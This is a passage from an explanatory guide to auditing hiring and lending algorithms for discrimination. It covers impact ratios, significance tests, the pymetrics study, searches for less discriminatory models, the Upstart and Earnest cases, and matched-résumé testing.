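s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. The formula divides the observed gap by the typical size of a chance gap. For the warehouse tool, p = 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5, so the typical chance gap is √(0.25 × 0.02) = 0.071. This gives z = 0.20 ÷ 0.071 = 2.8. If there were no underlying difference, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. By convention, auditors call a result outside that range statistically significant.

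| Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio | z | Probability of a gap this large by chance (p-value) | 95% range for the underlying gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 37% | −23 to 63 points |
| 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 | 2.8 | 0.5% | 6 to 34 points |
| 50,000 of 100,000 | 47,500 of 100,000 | 0.95 | 11 | Practically zero | 2.1 to 2.9 points |

With ten applicants of each sex, the auditor can conclude very little. Chance could easily produce the gap. The z formula is only a rough approximation for so few people, but an exact calculation gives about a 66% probability of a gap at least this large if the tool passes men and women at the same rate. The same data are also consistent with a gap of 60 points against women, so it would be wrong to report "no bias found". If a tool actually passed 60% of men and 40% of women, a test on ten of each would reach significance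 only about one time in eight. The EEOC gives this weakness as its reason for relying mainly on the four-fifths rule.

When the numbers are small, the agencies check whether one different hire would reverse the gap. If an employer hired 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), hiring one more Black applicant in place of a white applicant would reverse it. The agencies would not infer adverse impact from these numbers alone, but they would if the pattern continued. Under the EEOC's guidelines, an auditor with too few applicants can add evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the tool elsewhere. For example, ten warehouses that each passed 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women would together have passed 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the figures in the second row.

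In the second row, the ratio is well below 0.8 and chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The auditor can report a substantial disparity, which is the first step of a disparate impact claim, but can't yet say what caused it. The men who applied may have had more relevant experience, or a recruiting campaign may have brought in an unusual group of women, which the guidelines list as a reason to discount a low ratio. The p-value of 0.5% is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the tool had no tendency to favour either sex, not the probability that the tool is fair.

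The gap in the third row is almost certainly not due to chance, but it is small. At the men's rate, 2,500 more women would have passed. The z of 11 doesn't show whether that matters in practice, which is a judgement about the job and the people affected. With thousands of applicants, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, which is why *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) relies on the impact ratio instead. An audit should give the ratio, the test result and the number of people affected.

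### Comparing scores

An impact ratio applies only to the threshold that produced it. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) tested several pass marks on a language model's ratings of job candidates. With a pass mark of 3, it found near parity between races and between sexes. Only about 5% of candidates had scored below 3, so there was little room for a gap.

The standardized mean difference compares the scores themselves:

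d = (mean score of group 1 − mean score of group 2) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and the pooled version combines the two groups' standard deviations. Suppose men's warehouse scores average 64 with a standard deviation of 17, and women's average 57 with a standard deviation of 12. Dividing the 7-point difference by the pooled standard deviation, 14.7, gives a d of 0.48, so men average about half a standard deviation higher than women. d is useful when an employer ranks applicants instead of setting a pass mark, or when the vendor doesn't know what pass mark its customers will choose.

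The statistic d can miss differences at the top of the ranking. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 17 of the 100 men and 3 of the 100 women would pass a threshold of 80. If both sexes had a standard deviation of 14.7, d would still be 0.48, but about 14 men and 6 women would pass. An employer that interviews only the top few applicants also needs the selection rates at that level.

### Comparing errors

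When auditors know the true outcomes, they can check whether the tool makes more mistakes about one group. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses the equal opportunity difference. For the warehouse tool, this is the share of capable women who pass minus the share of capable men who pass.

Suppose 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women would make good supervisors. The tool passes 45 of the capable men and 30 of the capable women, along with 15 of the other men and 10 of the other women. It has passed 90% of the capable men and 60% of the capable women, so the difference is −30 percentage points. If instead 60 men and 40 women were capable, and the tool passed exactly those people, the difference would be zero. The tool passes 60 men and 40 women in both cases, so the impact ratio is the same.

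Employers rarely have the data for this comparison, because they don't learn how rejected applicants would have performed. In the first case, 45 of the 60 men who passed are capable, as are 30 of the 40 women. An employer that hired everyone who passed and then reviewed their work would find 75% of each group capable, but it wouldn't learn that the tool had turned away 20 capable women and only 5 capable men. Lenders have the same problem, since they observe repayment only for the loans they approved.

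One remedy is to pass a random subset of applicants through the first stage, whatever their scores, and see how they fare. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026) quotes Sarah Bana, a researcher at Chapman University, giving employers this advice. Doing so takes interview time and may lead to some bad hires. The outcome measure can also be biased, for example if managers underrate the women they supervise. Because a tool generally cannot equalise every error measure across groups when their base rates differ, the auditor should choose the measure before seeing the results.

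### Combined groups and repeated tests

A tool can pass separate bias tests for sex and race and still disadvantage Black women. Suppose 100 people in each of four groups apply, and the tool selects 50 white men, 60 white women, 60 Black men and 40 Black women. It selects 55% of men and 50% of women, a ratio of 0.91. It also selects 55% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. But it selects 40% of Black women, compared with 60% of white women and 60% of Black men, a ratio of 0.67.

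The EEOC's answers don't require this comparison of subgroups. The agencies reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex is unlikely to have an adverse impact on a subgroup. An auditor with enough applicants can check this assumption. The agencies also said that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may suggest discrimination.

Each extra group or job also adds another chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests 200 jobs that have no underlying gap should expect about 10 significant results. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict:

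1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare each with 5% multiplied by its position in the list and divided by the number of tests.
3. Find the last p-value that is no greater than its limit, and flag it and every smaller one.

Suppose the five lowest p-values among ten jobs are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.04, and the others are above 0.2. Without correction, the auditor flags five jobs. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits for those five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the auditor flags four. The Bonferroni limit is 0.005 for every job, so the auditor flags only one. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged jobs at or below 5%. An auditor who planned to test only one job doesn't need either correction.

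### How pooling jobs changes the result

Suppose the vendor's tool screens for two jobs, and 100 men and 100 women apply for each. For warehouse supervisors it passes 60 men and 40 women, and for payroll clerks it passes 40 men and 60 women. Across both jobs it passes 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women, so the impact ratio is 1. But the ratio for each job alone is 0.67.

Pooling decisions from two jobs can also create a gap that exists in neither. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply for one job, and 80% of each group pass. For the other job, 20 men and 80 women apply, and 20% of each group pass. Across both jobs, 68 of 100 men and 32 of 100 women pass, so the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.47.

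The federal guidelines call for a separate calculation for each job. That leaves fewer applicants in each test, so the auditor can sensibly combine sites that use the same tool at the same threshold for the same work. An auditor who combines different jobs needs a better reason and should also report the results for each job.

### The pymetrics study

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can stay hidden when real hiring decisions are pooled. The hiring vendor pymetrics gave the researchers records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as risk tolerance, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role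 from that of random people in its database. The model scores applicants from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. The researchers treat everyone else as rejected, because each position drew an average of about 2,400 applications and recruiters were unlikely to look at people the tool had not recommended.

Across all applications pooled together, Black applicants had a selection rate of 52.5% and white applicants 58.3%, a ratio of 0.90. Every other racial group also had a ratio above 0.8, which agrees with an earlier pooled analysis by pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues then separately tested each position for which at least 30 applicants had given their race. They counted a position as having an adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

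| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After Benjamini–Hochberg correction | Share of the group's applications that went to the positions in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.56% |
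| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.82% |

The correction removes 54 of the 136 positions flagged for Black applicants. The researchers treat the corrected figures as their main result but note that the uncorrected ones may matter just as much in enforcement, because the EEOC can investigate a single employer.

The last column counts applications. The shares of people who applied to at least one such position are higher, at 30.7% for Black applicants and 18.5% for Asian applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, mistakenly gives the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants. If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, 11,513 more Black applications and 29,320 more Asian applications would have succeeded.

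Averaging the ratios across similar jobs still hid most of the adverse impact in individual positions. The average ratio for Black applicants to computing and mathematical jobs was 0.81, yet 16.7% of those positions had an adverse impact on them after correction. The average ratios for Black and Asian applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering. Differences by sex were rarer, with 17 positions flagged for adverse impact on women and one for adverse impact on men.

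The combined groups look worse by one measure, the share of a group's applications that went to positions with an adverse impact on that group. This share was 43.8% for Black women and 35.4% for Black men. Part of the increase over 25.87% may come from the method, because dividing applicants into more and smaller groups tends to raise the highest selection rate, which is the one the other groups' rates are compared with.

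### What the pymetrics figures can support

The study provides strong evidence of disparities at many positions, but it doesn't establish that any employer broke the law. The researchers had no independent measure of how well the scores predicted job performance. They also couldn't tell whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model, or whom the employers hired. Many applicants lived outside the United States, and London was the most common city in the data. For positions abroad, the four-fifths rule is a convenient benchmark with no legal force.

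The cause is also uncertain. Players aren't asked for their name or race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before using it. Bana told Smith that the study has no causal evidence, but guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone close to the poverty line may be more cautious. The models also learn from each client's current employees, who may not be a diverse group.

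Race was missing for about 60% of applicants. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for it, and the researchers had no names to infer it from. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted, because they had to exclude positions with too few answers and couldn't count affected applicants who hadn't given their race. They are probably right about the total number of people affected, but the percentages could be off in either direction, because applicants who answer may differ from those who don't, and employers that let pymetrics ask may differ from those that don't.

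The data agreement gave pymetrics 30 days to review a paper before publication and ask for confidential information to be removed, but pymetrics could not veto the findings. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problem and have its efforts described in the publication. The researchers had access to the data until the end of 2025 and are not allowed to share it. Bommasani and colleagues have released their code, so others can check the method, but they can't rerun it on the same records.

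The vendor has not publicly answered the findings. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*). The radio programme Marketplace couldn't reach pymetrics either (*AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds*). In *Understanding Your Assessment*, an undated summary for applicants, pymetrics writes that its yearly New York audit "ensures that our hiring tools are legally compliant". But New York's official example appears to merge data across positions and employers, so an audit that follows it could miss the gaps this study found.

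Workday kept its tests confidential, and nothing comparable has been published about it. A vendor comparing the two cases could reasonably conclude that sharing data is a bad idea, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their paper will have this effect. They want legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

### Rejection by every employer

The researchers could use the same records to follow applicants from one employer to the next. pymetrics stores an applicant's gameplay and reuses it for any application within 330 days. It also used 42 of its models at more than one employer, so a person could apply to two companies and receive the same score from the same model.

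Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to exactly ten. The 10% figure is much more reliable because it is based on 35,712 people. The 4% figure has attracted more attention, but it represents only about 21 of 522 people.

Some applicants would be rejected everywhere they applied even if the decisions for each position were independent. The researchers calculated how often this would happen by combining the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to. As a rough illustration, if four positions each independently rejected 42% of applicants, the average in the data, all four would reject the same person about 3% of the time (0.42⁴). The observed rates of rejection everywhere were higher than the calculated rates for every number of applications the researchers examined.

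They then compared this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected by every company they applied to as often as they would be if the companies decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may come from relying on one vendor. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their résumés to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and a weak applicant may fail everywhere even if every employer uses a different method. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure applicant quality and that this affects their finding on repeated rejection.

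The researchers used a simulation to estimate how much applying more widely would help. They asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through its models, and obtained results for 939 people and 495 models. Every person received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers then limited each person to models that shared applicants with the models that had actually assessed that person. Under that limit, people would have to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

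An impact ratio can't detect this kind of harm, because a set of models could select every racial group at the same rate and still reject the same individuals each time. To test for this harm, an auditor needs records that link a person's applications across employers. The vendor is much more likely to have these records than any single employer is.

### Choices to record before the test

Two auditors can get different ratios from the same records if they make the following choices differently. An auditor should write down each choice before seeing any results and report any alternatives tried later.

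| Choice | How it can change the result | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | Merging two jobs with opposite gaps turns two ratios of 0.67 into 1 | The jobs and sites included, and how the audit treats withdrawals and repeat applications |
| Time window | If the threshold drops from 60 to 50 halfway through the year, the ratio is 0.67 and then 0.90, but 0.80 for the whole year | Start and end dates, with separate results for each version and threshold |
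| Threshold | The warehouse tool's ratio is 0.67 at a score of 60 and 0.90 at 50 | The threshold each employer really used |
| Reference group | Dividing the women's 40% by the overall rate of 50%, instead of the men's 60%, raises the ratio from 0.67 to 0.80 | The group with the highest rate, its size, and the minimum size for a reference group |
| Unknowns | With 40 of 200 applicants declining to state their race, a ratio of 0.83 could really be anywhere from 0.52 to 1.24 | The number of unknowns, their selection rate, and the possible range |

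## Finding a less discriminatory version of a model

After an auditor measures a gap, the vendor needs to know whether another version of the tool would work about as well with a smaller gap. A rejected applicant who can point to such a version may win a disparate impact claim at its third step.

### Why a search can succeed

Suppose two versions of the warehouse tool each reject 20 people who would have made good supervisors. One rejects 5 suitable men and 15 suitable women, and the other rejects 10 of each. If the two versions are otherwise alike, they are equally accurate, but the second treats women much better. Computer scientists call the existence of equally accurate but different models "model multiplicity". It arises partly because training involves chance, such as which records the program learns from and in what order, so two runs of the same program can produce different models.

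In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) trained about 4 million small models on public data about income, employment and mortgages. Among models trained in the same way, the gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5. They estimate that renting the computers would have cost about $165. A lender with millions of records should expect less variation, because chance has less effect when there is more data. It would also pay more to train each model.

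Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, prove that a vendor's objection that accurate predictions require unequal selection rates when base rates differ applies only to very accurate models. Suppose 60 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women who apply would make good supervisors. A perfect tool would pass exactly those people. To pass equal numbers of men and women, it would have to make at least 20 mistakes, by rejecting suitable men, passing unsuitable women, or both. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, a tool that already makes 20 or more mistakes among the 200 applicants is no more accurate than some set of decisions with no gap. The objection therefore holds in this example only if the tool is right more than 90% of the time. The proof doesn't supply a model that makes the decisions with no gap, since nobody knows in advance who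 is suitable.

### The methods and what they need

| Method | Example for the warehouse tool | What it needs | Where data on sex comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or replace inputs | Replace "years of unbroken employment" with total years of relevant work | The list of inputs and the ability to retrain | Measuring the gap |
| Change the target | Predict later job performance instead of "hired" | Records of the new outcome | Measuring the gap |
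| Train many models and choose one | Keep the model with the smallest gap among those that perform well enough | Computing time and unused test data | Measuring the gap and choosing |
| Add a fairness term to training | Penalise the model for a gap while it learns | The training code and the sex of people in the training records | Training |
| Move the threshold for everyone | Lower it from 60 to 50 | Evidence that people who score 50 to 59 can do the job | Measuring the gap |
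| Set separate thresholds | 60 for men and 54 for women | Each applicant's sex | Every decision |

Replacing an input often works better than deleting it, because the model still gets a measure of the same skill. Removing one input at a time can miss overlaps between inputs, so a thorough search also tests groups of inputs.

Changing the target, the outcome the model is trained to predict, usually takes longest because the employer may have to wait a year for performance reviews. But every model in a search shares the same target, so retraining cannot correct a bad one.

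Developers can search for a less discriminatory model by training versions that differ in their random choices, data sample or settings fixed before training, such as how many decision trees a model combines. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* recommends first comparing different families of model, which takes fewer resources than tuning one family in depth.

Hays and colleagues also offer a rule for when to stop training new models. If another model costs $100 to train and the company values each percentage point off the gap at $10,000, it should stop once it expects the next model to narrow the gap by less than 0.01 points. Their method calculates an upper limit on that expected gain, which the company could show to a court. In their experiments, the gain from each extra model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models. The calculation covers only the kind of retraining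 the company tried, so different inputs or a different target might narrow the gap further.

With a fairness term, the program minimises

prediction error + λ × gap between groups,

where λ sets how heavily the gap counts. At zero, the program considers only error. Raising λ narrows the gap in the training data, usually at some cost in accuracy. In a variant called adversarial debiasing, a second model looks for disparities in the first one's results and sends back corrections during training.

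Moving the threshold requires no retraining, but it changes how many people pass. At a threshold of 50, the warehouse tool passes 152 people instead of 100, so a manager has 52 more applications to read.

### Why an alternative can fail on new applicants

A search tends to pick models that happen to do well on the data used to compare them. Laufer and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that selects everyone in the old records who turned out well and every new applicant. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and shows no gap among the new applicants, but it is useless for hiring. They argue that an alternative should count only if it can reasonably be expected to perform at least as well, with a significantly smaller gap, on people it hasn't scored yet.

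The vendor should therefore divide its records into three parts, one to train the models, one to choose among them and one to measure the chosen model. Laufer and colleagues did this with up to 100 candidate models at a time. On data used to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, the decision tree with the smallest gap in the second part had a gap in the third part 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average candidate's, with no statistically significant loss of performance. On a smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, none of the searches reduced it significantly.

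The model Laufer and colleagues chose often did not have the smallest gap on fresh data. For decision trees on the income data, the chosen model had the smallest gap in the third part of the data 73% of the time. On the German data, this never happened more than 2% of the time, which is hardly better than picking one of the 100 models at random. A company that searches honestly will therefore sometimes reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, and the researchers caution against punishing it for that.

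A similar problem arises when a court judges a model in hindsight. Suppose a vendor chose arbitrarily between two models that looked identical before launch, and a year of real applicants then showed that the other model had a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues would judge that choice on the data the vendor had at the time, but they accept that the newer data is a better guide to which model it should use next. Amsterdam learned how much new applicants matter when it piloted a corrected welfare model.

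### How much performance to give up

Suppose the vendor also sells a tool that screens forklift drivers, and has found two alternatives to the current model. The vendor compares them by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen suitable applicant above a randomly chosen unsuitable one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Model | AUC | Loss of AUC | Impact ratio | No loss allowed | 1% loss allowed | 3% loss allowed |
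|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.780 | | 0.72 | | | |
| B | 0.778 | 0.26% | 0.80 | Fails | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| C | 0.760 | 2.56% | 0.88 | Fails | Fails | Qualifies |

If the vendor accepts no loss in AUC, it keeps the current model. If it accepts a loss of up to 1%, the minimum AUC is 0.772 and only B qualifies. If it accepts up to 3%, the minimum falls to 0.757 and both B and C qualify. The vendor should then choose C because it has the higher impact ratio.

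Given 1,000 pairs of one suitable and one unsuitable applicant, the current model would rank about 780 correctly, B 778 and C 760. If each model passes 60% of men, the current model passes 432 of every 1,000 women, B 480 and C 528. Statistics can't determine whether passing 96 more women with C justifies misranking 20 more pairs, because that depends on the consequences of a mistake. A manager can correct some mistakes at interview, but an employer that hires straight from the scores may end up with more unsafe drivers.

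The limit also needs to specify what the percentage is measured against. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so one could count only the current model's 0.280 above that as useful performance. C loses 7% of that 0.280, so it would fail a 3% limit defined this way.

The vendor should choose the tolerance before it sees the candidates and write down why. It can reasonably base the choice on, for example, the estimated cost of extra mistakes or the decline in performance the company already accepts before it retrains an ageing model. The vendor should also check that the alternative doesn't create a new gap or less accurate predictions for another group.

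### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart runs a lending platform whose model uses information about applicants' education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center argued that this penalised graduates of colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students, which Upstart disputed. That December, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed that the law firm Relman Colfax would monitor Upstart's model.

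Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants', the threshold below which the monitor required a search for a less discriminatory model. The monitor's team tried many combinations of inputs and settings and focused on two candidate models.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
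| Increase in prediction error, on Upstart's confidential scale | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratios | Higher for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Change in number of applicants accepting loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit estimates assume that the current model's predictions are correct, so they leave out money that lenders could earn from people it wrongly rejects.

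Relman Colfax found no court or agency that had set a numerical tolerance, so it used the current model's margin of error. It calculated that on a similar sample, the model's average error had about a 68% chance of falling within 10 points of the reported figure. It reasoned that Upstart had accepted that uncertainty when it launched the model, so the company should also accept an alternative within 10 points. Model 2 met this test, but Model 4 didn't.

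Upstart wanted to compare the models on the same data and measure the difference directly. This is the better way to tell whether one model is really more accurate, because an unusually difficult sample raises both models' errors. But a real difference can still be too small to matter. In one of the monitor's experiments, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period as its training data but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. Relman Colfax treats this result cautiously because the model was simplified and the inputs were chosen partly using later data.

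The monitor's tolerance also has a weakness, because it depends on a margin of error, which usually shrinks as the data grow. Relman Colfax acknowledges that using 15 test samples instead of five would have cut the range from 10 points to about 5. A company with enough data would tolerate almost no loss, however much applicants would benefit.

Part of the loss in accuracy also depended on what was being predicted. Upstart's error measure combined predictions of default and of early repayment, which reduces the interest investors receive. Model 2 was essentially as good as the current model at predicting default alone.

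Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so instead of formally recommending Model 2, the monitor asked Upstart to apply the same tolerance to future versions. Upstart refused, arguing that the investors and lenders who fund its loans are highly sensitive to accuracy. The monitorship ended in March 2024 without resolving this disagreement, according to Relman Colfax's final *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024). Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including a search whenever a group's ratio falls below 0.90. It told investors that its own approach could substantially reduce approval disparities, but the monitor did not validate this claim.

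Relman Colfax warns that companies will "rarely if ever" adopt a less discriminatory model if they insist that it perform as well as the current one. The current model has an advantage because its developers optimised it for the same measure they use to compare it with the alternatives.

### Whether the search itself is discrimination

Separate thresholds for men and women look most like disparate treatment, and using sex as an input raises the same objection. A fairness term is harder to classify because the finished model doesn't use an applicant's sex, but the training program used the sex of other people. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, report that some scholars consider race-aware systems unlawful disparate treatment, while others accept them with safeguards.

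One of Upstart's own changes used a borderline technique. Upstart groups colleges by their graduates' average income, and it adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group. If graduates of such a college earn 10% more than the average for those colleges, the model treats the college as 10% above the average for all colleges. Every applicant from the college gets the same adjustment, whatever their race, but the adjustment depends on the racial makeup of the student body.

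Choosing among models trained without data on race or sex is easier to defend. Whichever model the vendor picks, two applicants with identical résumés get identical scores, and no applicant is entitled to be judged by a particular model. The vendor uses data on sex only to compare the models' totals for men and women. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that model multiplicity makes a fairer alternative available in nearly all cases, so companies can avoid unnecessary disparities by making a reasonable effort to look for one.

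The vendor picks B over the current model because of its effect on women, and the Office of Legal Counsel objects to such purposes even when the change itself is neutral. Lenders face a related risk because the CFPB's new commentary prohibits neutral inputs chosen to advantage a protected group. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, raises the same concern about universities. After the Supreme Court restricted the use of race in admissions in 2023, a university could ignore race but select on postcode and parental income to reach its diversity goals.

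A few years ago, the CFPB was urging lenders to search for alternatives. Now a company could use the record of a search to help prove that it complied with the law, but an opponent could use the same record to help prove that the company acted because of race. A vendor can reduce this risk, though not fully answer the Office's objection, by finishing the search before it scores real applicants, keeping race and sex out of every candidate model, and recording evidence that the chosen model predicts job performance.

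If the company doesn't search, the person suing has to find the alternative. Fagan thinks claimants are well placed to do this if they get the test data. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, are less optimistic because claimants usually lack the data and computing power to build a comparable model. They propose training as few as seven small models and using them to estimate the smallest gap a large model could achieve at a given level of performance. They have so far tested the method only on artificial data, and it still requires the company to hand over a sample of its training data.

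### The Earnest settlement

In its $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest in 2025, Massachusetts banned particular inputs instead of setting a tolerance. Earnest's models may no longer use the average default rate or rank of an applicant's college. The company also may no longer automatically reject people without a green card or ask applicants for access to their social media accounts. The state's attorney general had alleged that Earnest failed to test its models for disparate impact, which Earnest denied.

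An investigator can check compliance with a ban on an input by reading the model's list of inputs. But a ban doesn't guarantee a smaller gap, because the model may recover some of the same information from permitted inputs, such as the type of degree. The settlement relies on yearly tests to detect this and requires separate yearly tests of automatic rejection rules. It doesn't specify what impact ratio would require a search for a less discriminatory model, or how much loss of performance Earnest must accept, so the question that divided Upstart and its monitor could arise again.

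Earnest had 180 days to review its compliance, another 90 to correct any problems and 60 more to report to the state. It must then report every year for three years.

### Testing again after launch

The settlement may require an extra test after events such as model updates, employee complaints, or changes in regulatory guidance or industry practice. The CFPB once required Upstart to give notice before making significant changes to its model. An employer that licenses a tool should ask its vendor for the same notice, because an update can change who passes without any decision by the employer. If a new version gives everyone three more points, people who used to score 57 will meet the warehouse's threshold of 60.

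Before the employer changes a threshold, it should recalculate the impact ratio using scores it already has. A change in who applies is easier to miss. If the warehouse starts recruiting through a technical college, its new applicants may have less work experience, and the model may score them less accurately. The employer can decide in advance to retest when the average score or the share of missing answers moves by a set amount, and whenever it starts using the tool at a new site or for a new job.

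A retest should measure performance as well as the gap, and include the alternatives the vendor rejected. Model B qualified under a 1% tolerance because its AUC was 0.778. If its AUC falls to 0.755 on new applicants while C's stays at 0.760, the reason for preferring B no longer holds.

The warehouse employer could log each application and keep the log for four years, as Earnest must. The log could contain:

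- the inputs, the score, and the version and threshold in use;
- the job, site and date;
- the tool's recommendation, the final decision, and the reason for any difference;
- the later job performance of those hired;
- the applicant's sex and any other group data, in a separate file that hiring managers can't open.

The employer should save the inputs as well as the scores. It can then ask the vendor to score last year's applicants with a new version before launch, and compare the two versions' impact ratios for the same people.

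## Testing a system from outside with matched applications

Rejected applicants, journalists and university researchers rarely see an employer's logs, but they can run a matched test by submitting their own applications that differ only in a signal such as a first name. If the tester assigns the names at random, a difference in results too large to be explained by chance must be caused by the name. An impact ratio can't support that conclusion, because it compares real applicants, who differ in other ways too.

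### From landlords to employers

In the housing version of the test, a Black tester and a white tester with similar incomes and the same story ask a landlord about the same flat, then compare the answers. The digital rights group EFF says the federal government also uses paired tests. New York City's human rights commission has helped stage them with landlords and employers, according to Kline, Rose and Walters's *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022).

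Testing employers with résumés is cheaper than sending people to apply. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, as Gao, Jiang and Yan recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026).

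The best benchmark for human employers is an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 very large US companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, and being over 40 lowered it by 0.6 points. Men and women were contacted equally often on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Bommasani and colleagues later compared the pymetrics records with this experiment.

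Because each company received hundreds of applications, the researchers could also judge companies individually. They concluded that 23 discriminated against Black applicants, and expected about one of those to be a false alarm. The 23 companies accounted for nearly 40% of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

The experiment tested recruiters and software together. Gaps varied little between the outside firms that run companies' hiring websites, so screening software probably didn't cause the differences between companies. Where an employer required a personality test, the researchers filled in answers that would pass, so their results provide no evidence about bias in such tests.

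### Designing the test

The tester first chooses a signal and checks that people, or the software, read it as intended. Kline and colleagues used first names that belong to people of one race more than 90% of the time. They paired these with surnames to make about 500 full names for each group, so that no single name could decide the result. Names also hint at family income and education, but the researchers found no clear differences between first names within the same race and sex, which suggests that employers reacted mainly to race and sex. *AgentFairBench* (2026) warns that Hispanic names are harder to use because they don't isolate race.

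Finding no gap between matched applications doesn't show equal treatment if the system can't detect the applicants' groups. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, showed four language models 504 résumés and asked which group each applicant belonged to. The models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the white ones 8%. When they missed, they mostly answered that they couldn't tell. Comparing Black and white applicants in that experiment is therefore closer to comparing Black applicants with applicants of no stated race.

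A graduation date on a résumé can signal age, and an award or club can signal disability. An extra line may help or hurt an applicant regardless of what it says, so the matched application needs a comparable line. When Kline and colleagues tested the effect of listing an LGBTQ club, they listed an academic or political club for some other applicants.

The application templates should cover a range of quality, because an audit can't detect a gap between groups if the tool passes or rejects every test application. A recruiter would notice two identical résumés, so Kline and colleagues varied schools, jobs and layouts at random. If software scores one résumé at a time, an auditor can submit the same résumé twice under different names.

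The number of pairs needed depends on the smallest gap worth finding and on how often the two applications in a pair get different results. If the results differ in 15% of pairs, the tester needs about 1,300 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 percentage points. Detecting a gap of 1 point with the same probability would take about 11,800 pairs.

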